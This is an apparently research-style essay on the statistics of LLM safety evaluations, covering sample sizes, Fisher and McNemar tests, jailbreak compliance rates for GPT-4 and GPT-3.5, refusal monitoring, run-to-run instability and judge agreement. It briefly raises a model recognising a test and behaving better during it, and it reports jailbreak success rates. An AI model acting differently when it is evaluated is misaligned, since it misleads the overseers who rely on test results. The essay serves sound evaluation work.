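The normal approximation behind the table becomes unreliable with 10 or 20 prompts, especially when one condition produces no harmful answers. Fisher's exact test then gives a simple minimum for a significant difference. Suppose the model complies with none of n prompts under one condition and k of n under the other. If the condition made no difference, the chance that all k compliances would fall under the second condition is C(n, k) / C(2n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts from n. The two-sided p-value is twice this, because the reverse result would be equally extreme. For 5 compliances in 10 prompts, the p-value is 2 × 252 / 15,504, or 0.033.

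| Prompts per condition | Compliances needed, against zero | p-value | p-value with one fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 (50%) | 0.033 | 0.087 |
| 20 | 5 (25%) | 0.047 | 0.106 |
| 50 | 6 (12%) | 0.027 | 0.056 |

Six compliances in one condition against zero in the other are significant at any sample size, because the chance that all six fall in a given condition is at most (1/2)⁶, which gives a two-sided p-value of at most 0.031. Five against zero are significant only with 24 prompts or fewer per condition. A paper that reports a rise from 0 in 20 to 4 in 20 has not shown a significant change, even though 20% compliance with harmful requests might look alarming.

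These minimums also show that the table understates the detectable effects at the smallest sample sizes. From a base rate of 1%, Fisher's test has 80% power with 10 prompts only if the true rate rises by about 60 percentage points, compared with 45 in the table. With 20 prompts, the rate must rise by about 33 points instead of 30.

Improvements are even harder to detect, because a rate that starts low has little room to fall. Suppose a new safeguard eliminates a harmful-compliance rate of 10%. With 20 prompts, the result is significant only if the unprotected model complies at least five times, which happens in 4% of experiments. With 50 prompts, it must comply at least six times, which happens in 38% of experiments. With 100 prompts, the chance of a significant result rises to 94%.

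In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, on its own answers and checked whether it still refused harmful requests. A check with 10 prompts showed a 10-point drop in safety, equal to one prompt, but the drop disappeared when they used 50. Enlarging the check cost two dollars. Three repeats of the measurement then gave drops of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, and only the 11.5-point drop was significant. They conclude that any change is smaller than about 11 points, but do not claim that the training had no effect on safety.

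### Why significant effects from small tests are too large

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. In the earlier example of a rate that doubled from 20% to 40%, every experiment that detected the rise overestimated it. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes two kinds of error in significant results. A Type S (sign) error is a significant result in the wrong direction, such as an apparent fall in compliance when the true rate rose. A Type M (magnitude) error is an overestimate of the effect's size. It is measured by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

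Power and the sign-error rate depend only on the true effect D and the standard error s. The chance of a significant result in the right direction is Φ(D/s − 1.96), and the chance of one in the wrong direction is Φ(−D/s − 1.96), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. Power is the sum of these two chances, and the sign-error rate is the wrong-direction chance divided by the power.

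Suppose an experiment has 20 prompts per condition and the true rate rises from 10% to 20%. The standard error of the gap is √((0.09 + 0.16)/20), or 11.2 points, so a gap must reach about 22 points to be significant. Any significant estimate of the rise will therefore be more than double the true 10 points. The table shows how this changes with the number of prompts.

| Prompts per condition | Power | Smallest significant gap | Average significant gap |
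|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 22 points | 28 points |
| 50 | 29% | 14 points | 18 points |
| 100 | 52% | 10 points | 14 points |
| 200 | 81% | 7 points | 11 points |

Fisher's test is stricter with 20 prompts. It has about 7% power, and a gap must be at least 25 points to be significant. Significant gaps average about 31 points, around three times the true effect, so a researcher who plans a follow-up based on such a result will use too few prompts.

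Sign errors are much rarer than exaggeration. In the example with 20 prompts, about 1.5% of significant results point the wrong way. Sign errors become a serious problem when power falls below about 10%. If the true rate rose only from 10% to 12%, roughly a quarter of significant results from 20 prompts would show a fall. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter (p = 0.015). Other research suggests that any true difference is well under one point. Even if it were a full point, significant results from a survey of that size would exaggerate it eightfold on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

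Effects found in small experiments sometimes shrink when researchers enlarge the sample. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) altered the internal workings of language models to change how empathetic their answers were. One effect fell from +1.38 to +0.62 on its rating scale when the sample grew from 8 to 50, and the new interval included zero. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) found an effect of +0.054 (p = 0.021) with 12 items, but −0.005 with 25. The study had originally planned to use five items, too few to meet its own success criterion however large the effect. Its pilot also underestimated the variation between items, implying that the smallest detectable effect would be 0.071 with 10 items, but it was 0.133 with 12.

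Any power calculation needs an assumed true effect, and the advice on how to choose one conflicts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends the smallest change that would alter a decision. Gelman and Carlin warn that the true effect may be much smaller than that, so this assumption can make a study look more informative than it is. They prefer estimates from outside research, but caution that published estimates are often exaggerated too. For planning a safety test, the smallest change that matters seems the better choice, because the test is meant to detect a change of that size. Gelman and Carlin's approach is more useful for interpreting a surprising result afterwards, when the reader needs to judge how large an effect was plausible to begin with.

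Gelman later wrote, in *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016), that he would not typically use these calculations himself, because he doesn't want to summarise evidence by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised, since the original paper recommended them both before and after data collection. They disagree about whether researchers should calculate these errors routinely, but the arithmetic still applies whenever authors or journals pay more attention to significant results.

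### What a clean result is worth

Safety tests often aim to show that a model gives no harmful answers. After 520 prompts without one, the rule of three puts the true rate below about 0.6%. Kaur asks how much such a result should change someone's mind about whether a model is risky or acceptably safe. The measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the model is risky divided by its probability if the model is safe. If the risky model's harm rate is p and the safe model's is r times p, then the likelihood ratio for n prompts with no harmful answers is

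Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ.

The odds that the model is risky after the test equal the odds before the test multiplied by Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth. The table uses AdvBench's 520 prompts and assumes that the safe model responds harmfully half as often as the risky one.

| Risky model's harm rate | Chance of a clean result if risky | Chance if safe | Shift in odds towards safety |
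|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 13.7 times |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 1.3 times |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 1.03 times |

When harm is rare, both models will probably pass, so a pass is weak evidence of which one was tested. For small p, the logarithm of Λ is approximately −np(1 − r), so the strength of the evidence depends on np, the expected number of harmful answers from the risky model. If harm is ten times rarer, the same evidence takes about ten times as many prompts. Shifting the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. No public benchmark in the audit has close to 46,049 prompts. The most catastrophic harms may be rarer still, though Kaur acknowledges that nobody has measured their rates well.

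Kaur also claims that when harm is common enough, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results can be evidence that the model is safe. With 520 prompts and a risky rate of 1%, the risky model would give 5.2 harmful answers on average and the safe one 2.6. One harmful answer therefore favours the safe model by about 7 to 1, and zero harmful answers favour it by nearly 14 to 1. A single harmful answer is evidence for the risky model only if the risky rate is below about 0.27%.

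The likelihood ratio also depends on which two rates the analyst compares. A clean result would be unusual even for a model with a rate of 0.5%, and the more natural conclusion is that the true rate is lower than both of the rates compared. The upper bound from the rule of three doesn't depend on that choice, so a report should include it even if it also gives a likelihood ratio.

Testers can sometimes get more evidence from each attempt instead of adding prompts. Kaur invents an example in which a skilled attacker has a 90% chance of getting harmful answers from a risky model and a 10% chance with a safe one. A single failed attempt then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the chances were 90% and 85%, a failure would multiply the odds by only 1.5. To interpret a failed attack, testers therefore need to know how often the attack works on acceptably safe models as well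 as risky ones, and the rate for safe models is difficult to establish.

The exponent n in Kaur's formula counts every prompt as independent evidence. Benchmarks often contain groups of similar prompts that a model tends to answer alike, so 520 prompts may provide much less information than the formula assumes. A hundred messages from an attacker who adapts each one to the previous reply count as one attempt. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would bias every answer in the same direction, and adding prompts would not average that out.

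Kaur also compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. By a measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. However, those messages came from ordinary users, and prompts designed to imitate attackers ought to look different.

The choice of benchmark can reverse a result. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) measured the harmfulness of a small Llama model before and after fine-tuning it on school mathematics problems. The fine-tuned model was less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent, a disagreement that adding prompts to either benchmark would not resolve.

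## The same questions asked twice: ChatGPT in March and June 2023

A researcher can rule out differences between benchmarks by putting the same questions to an old and a new version of a model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI offered developers frozen versions of both, called snapshots, from March and June 2023. Chen and colleagues compiled 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, such as how to make money illegally. They put them to each snapshot at a temperature of 0.1 and labelled the answers by hand, then repeated the test with a popular jailbreak prompt. The table shows how often the models gave a direct answer.

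| Model and prompt | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-4, jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI probably gave GPT-4 a stronger safety layer in June, while GPT-3.5 became less conservative. The evidence is much stronger for the change in GPT-4 than for the change in GPT-3.5.

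### Counting the flips

Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.10 for GPT-3.5's rise from 2 answers to 8, but it doesn't account for the paired design, in which the same questions were asked on both dates. Each question has one of four possible outcomes, and the letters stand for the number of questions with each outcome.

| | Answered in June | Refused in June |
|---|---|---|
| **Answered in March** | a | b |
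| **Refused in March** | c | d |

With n questions, the March rate is (a + b)/n and the June rate is (a + c)/n, so the change from March to June is (c − b)/n. Only the questions whose label flipped, counted by b and c, affect it.

The exact McNemar test, a version of a method that Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the flips. If the two snapshots have the same overall rate, a question that flips is equally likely to go from refusal to answer or from answer to refusal. The number of flips in one direction then behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. If m is the smaller of b and c, and the two are unequal, this is

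p = 2 × [C(b+c, 0) + C(b+c, 1) + … + C(b+c, m)] / 2^(b+c).

If six questions flip, all in the same direction, m is 0 and the p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. Five flips in one direction give 0.0625, so a two-sided test needs at least six flips to reach significance, however many questions the researcher asks. Many textbooks use an approximation based on (b − c)²/(b + c), which gives 0.014 for six flips to none, but the exact version is safer with so few flips.

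GPT-3.5 answered six more questions in June than in March, but more than six may have switched between refused and answered, because in June it may have refused one or both of the questions it had answered in March.

| Answered on both dates | Refusal to answer | Answer to refusal | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.070 |
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.109 |

All three rows produce the same published rates of 2% and 8%, but only one is significant. To tell which row is correct, a reader needs one more number, such as the share of questions that flipped. Chen and colleagues define such a measure, mismatch, as how often two versions give different answers to the same prompt. A mismatch of 6%, 8% or 10% in the answer-or-refusal labels would identify the row. They also say they released all their prompts and the models' responses, so others can count the flips. A paper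 that compares two conditions on the same prompts should print the four counts.

The missing count doesn't matter for GPT-4. Its total fell from 21 to 5, so at least 16 questions must have flipped from answer to refusal. If none flipped the other way, the p-value is 0.00003. In the least favourable case, it had refused in March all five questions that it answered in June. That makes 21 flips to refusal and 5 to answer, and the p-value is still 0.0025. The fall from 78 to 31 under the jailbreak gives a p-value below 0.00001 however the flips were distributed.

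For GPT-3.5 under the jailbreak, the percentages are enough to fill in the whole table, because the model answered everything in March. All four changes must therefore be from answer to refusal, which gives a p-value of 2/16, or 0.125. GPT-3.5 appears to have become slightly less strict on plain questions and slightly stricter under the jailbreak, but neither change is well established.

### When pairing adds power

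The benefit of pairing depends on whether the model tends to answer the same questions under both conditions. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two rates. The standard error of the difference is

SE = √([p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂) − 2Cov] / n), where Cov = a/n − p₁p₂.

This is the formula for independent answers with one extra term, the covariance. The covariance is positive when the model answers more of the same questions on both dates than it would if the two sets of answers were unrelated. Subtracting it removes the variation caused by some questions being easier to refuse than others.

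If GPT-3.5 answered the same two questions on both dates, the covariance is 0.02 − 0.0016 = 0.0184, and the standard error falls from 3.1 to 2.4 percentage points. An experiment would then need about 120 questions instead of about 200 to have 80% power to detect a rise from 2% to 8%. If it answered entirely different questions on the two dates, the covariance is slightly negative and pairing does not reduce the standard error.

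Pairing also doesn't help with the imaginary Model A, which had a 20% chance of complying with any prompt, because the covariance is zero. The same is true whenever one condition produces 0% or 100%, because the results in that condition don't vary. For the change from 100% to 96%, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.12, almost the same as McNemar's 0.125. Pairing is therefore less useful in safety experiments, where a model often refuses every prompt in the baseline condition.

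The gain from pairing can be large when both rates are well away from zero and most answers are stable. Chen and colleagues also gave the models 340 questions from a medical licensing exam. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points from 86.6%, or by about 15 questions, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.14. But only 12.2% of its answers changed, or about 41. In the least favourable case, 28 answers went from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.03. If some of the 41 changes were from one wrong answer to another, fewer answers switched between right and wrong, and the p-value is lower. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Wang that found paired comparisons could be several times more powerful.

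McNemar's test detects only a change in the overall rate. If ten questions flip each way, the p-value is 1, even though 20 answers have changed. To find out whether the new version changed individual answers, a researcher must compare the number of flips between versions with the number that occur when the same version answers twice. Chen and colleagues did this for a survey of 1,506 opinion questions. The share that GPT-3.5 answered rose by about two percentage points between March and June, but 27% of its opinions changed. Running the same snapshot twice changed 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June, so randomness explains only a small part of the 27%.

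Kaplan calls these reruns the closest published counterpart to his own null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. But the reruns covered the opinion survey, so they don't show how often a model will, by chance, answer a sensitive question it refused before.

### Did GPT-4 get worse?

The sensitive questions received less attention than the mathematics and programming tests, whose results many readers took as proof that GPT-4 had deteriorated. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the paper showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model gains most of its capabilities in pre-training, which is expensive and which developers do not repeat for the largest models. Developers regularly adjust its behaviour through fine-tuning, which is much cheaper and can stop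 a model from displaying an ability it still has.

Narayanan and Kapoor also found flaws in the tests. In the original version of the paper, the mathematics task was to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. They tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In the programming task, code counted as a failure if the model added any text around it, and nobody checked whether the code was correct.

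A revised version of the paper, dated October 2023, addresses both points. It mixes 500 primes with 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's overall accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% on primes but rose from 70.4% to 99.8% on composite numbers, which supports much of the criticism. The March version did not answer "prime" every time, although these composite numbers included easier ones than Narayanan and Kapoor had used. In the programming task, the share of usable answers fell from 52% to 10% when Chen and colleagues ran the output as it stood, but rose from 52% to 70% when they removed the extra text. They still argue that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions.

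Narayanan and Kapoor report that Zaharia confirmed the paper did not accuse OpenAI of degrading GPT-4 on purpose. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

None of this casts doubt on the counts for the sensitive questions, and a safety test is meant to measure behaviour. But the sensitive questions have the same weakness as the original list of primes, because the right response is always the same. A model that refuses more often in general will score better on them, just as a model that always answers "prime" will score perfectly on a list of primes. GPT-4 also went from answering 97.6% of the opinion survey in March to less than a quarter of it in June, so it may have become less likely to answer in general rather than better at recognising harmful requests. Adding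 harmless questions that resemble the sensitive ones would have helped separate these two explanations.

### Why two dates do not make a trend

The fall from 21% to 5% is good evidence that two snapshots of GPT-4 differ on questions like these, but not that GPT-4 was becoming steadily stricter. The snapshots were frozen, so the data cover only one change between versions. If strictness varied at random from version to version, the later of two versions would be stricter half the time. As with Cisco's suggestion about DeepSeek's training, adding questions would not help, because a claim about a trend needs more versions. Four versions would fall in order from least to most strict by chance only once in 24 times, though a proper trend test must also allow for the uncertainty in each rate. Over the same three months, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 moved in opposite directions on the plain questions.

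*ChatLog* (2023), which tracked ChatGPT for several months, shows how much a measured change can depend on the dates compared. On a test of recognising emotions in text, ChatGPT scored 24.90% in June, 28.88% in July and 25.10% in September. Comparing June with July suggests a clear improvement, but by September the score was almost back to its June level. Across the study's tests, the notable changes came between March and April and between June and July, and performance was stable in between. *Changing Tunes*, a 2026 study that asked leading models 200 political questions over 36 weeks, found small shifts in political leaning that often coincided with new releases.

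Comparisons between dates are harder to interpret when different teams collected the data. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared its tests from October 2025 with another team's results from August. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive behaviour in conversations through OpenAI's API. In October, that ratio was roughly reversed under the same model name. Differences in procedure could have contributed to the reversal, but they are less likely to explain all of it because GPT-4o's results were roughly the same in both sets. The comparison covers only two dates, so it can't establish a trend.

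### Refusals over a summer

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) followed refusals over more dates. Its system, AI Watchman, was designed to run every two weeks. It asked models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and searched the responses for phrases and error codes that indicate a refusal. Because these requests are not harmful, the study mostly measures excessive caution. In September 2025, refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. The table compares selected batches, in which some pages count more than once because they belong to several topics.

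| Model | Date in 2025 | Items tested | Refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (English) | 14 August | 3,774 | 96 | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek (English) | 29 August | 1,480 | 69 | 4.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26 August | 3,774 | 183 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 September | 3,774 | 194 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 | 15 August | 3,774 | 29 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | 2 September | 3,774 | 44 | 1.2% |

The near-doubling of DeepSeek's refusal rate in two weeks is almost certainly an artefact, even though a test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.0001. The five complete earlier batches produced between 94 and 98 refusals each, while the batch of 29 August covered less than half the items. Dai and colleagues found only seven pages that DeepSeek refused on some dates and answered on others. Nearly all of the 69 refusals in the incomplete batch must therefore involve pages that DeepSeek refused every time, and that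 batch happened to contain a large share of them. Comparing only the items tested on both dates would have removed most of the apparent rise.

GPT-4.1's refusals, by contrast, rose only from 183 to 194, but 173 pages changed label at least once during the study. Many of these changes may have little to do with safety, since GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 69.8% of its refusals. For GPT-5, the rise from 29 to 44 refusals gives a p-value of about 0.10 in Fisher's test. A paired test might give a clearer answer, but it requires the number of items that flipped in each direction, which the totals don't show.

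Dai and colleagues highlight larger changes within single topics. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September, and they suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to outside pressure. They began with ten pages per topic, so this was probably a rise from two refusals to six. Even if the only changes were four pages going from answered to refused, the p-value would be 0.125. The topic also stood out among 421, and with that many topics, a large change in at least one is much more likely to occur by chance.

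They also checked how consistent the refusals were for abortion. GPT-4.1 had begun to refuse the page titled "Abortion", so they asked it another 100 times to repeat that page. It explicitly refused 88 times and failed to comply in less direct ways the other 12. It never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers in 100 attempts, but it refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times out of 100. It had not refused that page in the regular batches, so either its behaviour had changed since then or it had happened not to refuse in those single attempts.

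Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased. The reruns show that refusals were common by September, but not how common they were before. Even if GPT-4.1 had always explicitly refused the "Abortion" page 88% of the time, any single earlier run would have had a 12% chance of recording no explicit refusal. Measuring the change would have required repeated answers on both dates. Dai and colleagues estimate that monitoring costs roughly $11,000 to $14,000 a year, and that repeating every query to obtain error bounds could raise this a hundredfold.

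## One answer per prompt or many: 876 prompts under 20 settings

The value of repeating a prompt depends on how much a model's answers to it vary. Erik Larsen measured this variation in *The Instability of Safety*, revised in October 2026. He gave 876 harmful prompts, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, to four open models that are small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed is the starting number for the software's random choices, so changing it can change the answer.

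A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 answers as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. A prompt counted as flipped if its labels were not all the same. The table shows the share of prompts that flipped across the five runs at each temperature, and across all 20 runs.

| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
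| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

A prompt counts as flipped if even one run gets a different label, so the flip rate rises with the number of runs. If a model departs from its usual label in 5% of runs, a prompt has a 23% chance of flipping in five runs and a 64% chance in 20. This is partly why the last column is the highest. It also means flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable.

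Many flips also involve partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate across the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. When he counted it as compliance, the rate was 17.8%. Stability also varied by topic. He called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed, and 89% of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking. A set without copyright requests would probably make the same models look much steadier.

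### Why labels change at temperature zero

Between 5% and 12% of prompts still flipped at temperature zero, which should make repeated runs identical. Llama gave exactly the same text in all five runs for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%.

Larsen thinks the likely cause is computer arithmetic. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

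Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested this explanation on three models even smaller than Larsen's. The test used 55 cases in which a label had changed with the batch. In reruns, 22 of the labels changed again with ordinary software, and none changed with software designed to give the same result whatever the batch.

The judge can also cause flips. Claude labelled Larsen's answers at its default temperature of 1.0, so it could label the same text differently on two occasions. Among prompts that received five identical answers at temperature zero, Claude gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 prompts for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at this temperature therefore came from the judge alone. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it would have given mixed labels to about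 51 of the 876 even if the answers never changed. Kadadekar reviewed another 63 apparent label changes by hand and judged only 17 to be genuine. Most of the rest were scoring errors, such as failing to recognise a reworded refusal.

### Do larger models vary as much?

Larsen warns that larger models may behave differently, and nobody seems to have repeated his test on them. On other tasks, larger models do vary between runs. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim. At temperature zero, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs on one occasion and 3 of 20 on another, a difference well within chance (p = 0.45). Claude Opus 4.1, used through its website, refused in all 15 runs.

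A broader test suggests that such inconsistency affects a minority of prompts. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked models to write fallacious arguments, running each of 1,200 combinations of claim and prompt five times. GPT-5.5 refused every time for 48.4% of the combinations and never for 44.1%, which leaves 7.5% with mixed results. That is lower than most of the five-run figures in Larsen's table, but his judge used three labels and his prompts were different. His range of 18% to 28% is good evidence about small open models but not about the largest ones.

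### A wrong label is not a wrong average

For Llama 3.1 8B, the label from one answer matched the majority label of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. Using three answers raised the match rate to 95.1%, and using ten raised it to 97.8%. Larsen concludes that tests with a single answer per prompt are unreliable, because they mislabel about 7.5% of prompts.

The 92.5% measures how consistent the model's responses are. It is the average share of a prompt's 20 labels that match the majority label, and no person checked whether the majority was right. The labels also come from a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B. Claude's labels for the same model give 94.4%. At a fixed temperature, one answer matched the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at 1.0. These figures somewhat overstate consistency because each answer is itself part of the majority. If a model complied at random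 half the time, an answer would still match the majority of five 69% of the time.

The 7.5% is a bigger concern for identifying which prompts a model complies with than for estimating its harmful-compliance rate, because some of the errors turn refusals into compliances and others do the reverse. If the model complies with prompt i with probability xᵢ, a single run records compliance with that same probability, so using one run per prompt adds noise to the average over all prompts but doesn't bias it.

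Majority voting can bias the estimated compliance rate. Model A, the imaginary model with a 20% chance of complying with any prompt, would appear to comply with 10.4% of prompts if a researcher ran each one three times and kept the majority label, and with 5.8% if the researcher ran each one five times. To estimate the rate, researchers should average the runs instead.

Repeated tests suggest that single-run errors largely cancel. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), repeating a test at temperature zero changed 1.0% to 4.3% of the labels, but changes in one direction nearly offset those in the other. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected answers from 13 models twice, and the models' refusal rates on the 138 questions used both times differed between the two collections by an average of 3 percentage points.

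Repeated asking raises the chance that a model will comply at least once. A model with a 5% chance of complying with a prompt on each run has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, argues that tests with three runs or fewer underestimate the risk of repeated use. This is true of the chance of at least one failure, but using few runs doesn't bias the estimated average failure rate downwards.

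Temperature can change the true rate as well as the noise. In a preliminary test with 100 runs per prompt, Broadwater found that failures rose from 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at 1.0. In Larsen's study, compliance was lowest at 1.0, possibly because the answers became less coherent. Because his 20 runs span different temperatures, some of the flips across them may reflect real effects of temperature rather than noise.

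### Ten runs of 20 prompts, or one run of 200

Miller's split of the variance between prompts and answers extends to several runs per prompt. Call the variance of the probabilities xᵢ B, for between prompts. A single answer to prompt i has variance xᵢ(1−xᵢ); call the average of this W, for within prompts. If a researcher draws n prompts at random and averages k independent runs of each, W is divided by k:

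Var = (B + W/k) / n.

More prompts reduce both parts of the variance, but more runs per prompt reduce only the W part. If the mean rate is μ, then B = E[x²] − μ² and W = μ − E[x²], so B + W is always μ(1−μ). The ordinary binomial standard error is therefore correct with one run per prompt, however the variance is split between B and W.

With a mean rate of 20%, B and W must add up to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The table uses B = 0.10 and W = 0.06 and shows four ways to divide 200 answers among prompts.

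| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Standard error of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 7.3 points |
| 50 | 4 | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 2 | 3.6 points |
| 200 | 1 | 2.8 points |

Asking 20 prompts once each would give a standard error of 8.9 points. The other 180 answers in the first row reduce it by only 1.6 points, and even unlimited runs of those 20 prompts would leave it at 7.1 points. The 200 answers in that row give about the same precision as asking 30 prompts once each. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 2.8 points, which is much too small.

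Repeats can add even less information than this. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, collected at least 6,338 answers from each model by repeating its questions at temperature zero. The repeats were so similar that a typical model's answers carried about as much information as 227 independent ones.

Larsen's results give a rough estimate of B and W for harmful prompts. When he counted partial compliance as refusal, 2.4% of a prompt's labels differed from the majority on average. If a share d of a prompt's labels differ, the variance within that prompt is d(1−d), which lies between d/2 and d because d is at most one half. W is therefore between 0.012 and 0.024. The four models complied with about 6% of requests on average, so B + W is about 0.057. Differences between prompts therefore account for roughly 60% to 80% of the variance, so even unlimited runs per prompt would shrink the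 standard error by at most about a quarter.

### When extra runs are worth buying

Miller advises adding runs only until W/k is small compared with B. In his example with evenly spread probabilities, where W is twice B, two runs cut the variance by a third compared with one run, and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. In the 20-prompt example above, three runs instead of one lower the standard error from 8.9 to 7.7 points, and ten lower it only to 7.3.

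For estimating a single rate, new prompts are always better than extra runs if they take no more resources. But someone may have to write and check each new prompt. If preparing a prompt takes c times the resources of running it once, the most efficient number of runs per prompt is about √(cW/B). With W/B = 0.6 and c = 20, this gives three or four runs. A researcher who has used only 50 of HarmBench's 400 prompts can add more with almost no preparation, so c is close to zero and one run per prompt is best.

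Extra runs help much more when the claim covers only the prompts in the test, because B then drops out of the formula. With 20 prompts, the standard error falls from 5.5 points with one run to 1.7 with ten.

Repeated runs also help in paired comparisons. When the same prompts appear under both conditions, B measures only how much the effect of the condition varies from prompt to prompt, which may be small. The randomness of the answers does not cancel, so W includes it from both conditions. Suppose each condition has the variances above and the prompts' compliance probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 between conditions. B is then 2 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.02, while W is 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12. With 20 prompts, running each prompt ten times per condition instead of once reduces the standard error of the difference from 8.4 to 4.0 points. Running 200 prompts once per condition would reduce it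 further, to 2.6 points.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in paired comparisons, randomness in the answers usually adds more noise than differences between questions. On a coding test with 164 problems, averaging over many runs reduced the smallest significant difference between typical models from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, so averaging could help less in safety tests, especially if the models nearly always refuse.

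### Two judges, two compliance rates

Averaging over runs can remove random inconsistency in the judge, but not a tendency to be too strict or too lenient. Larsen had both judges label the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5, which gave 35,005 usable pairs of labels. The judges agreed on 89.1%. Both labelled most answers as refusals, however, so they would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

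κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Chance agreement is 71.2%, so kappa is (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712), or 0.62. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Larsen calls 0.62 substantial agreement, which is the conventional label.

The judges agreed much less about compliance, the label that matters most. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 5.6% of the answers as compliance, and Claude labelled 8.3%. Of the 3,453 answers that at least one judge labelled as compliance, both gave that label to only 1,417 (41%). Claude labelled 940 answers as compliance that Llama labelled as refusal, while the reverse happened six times.

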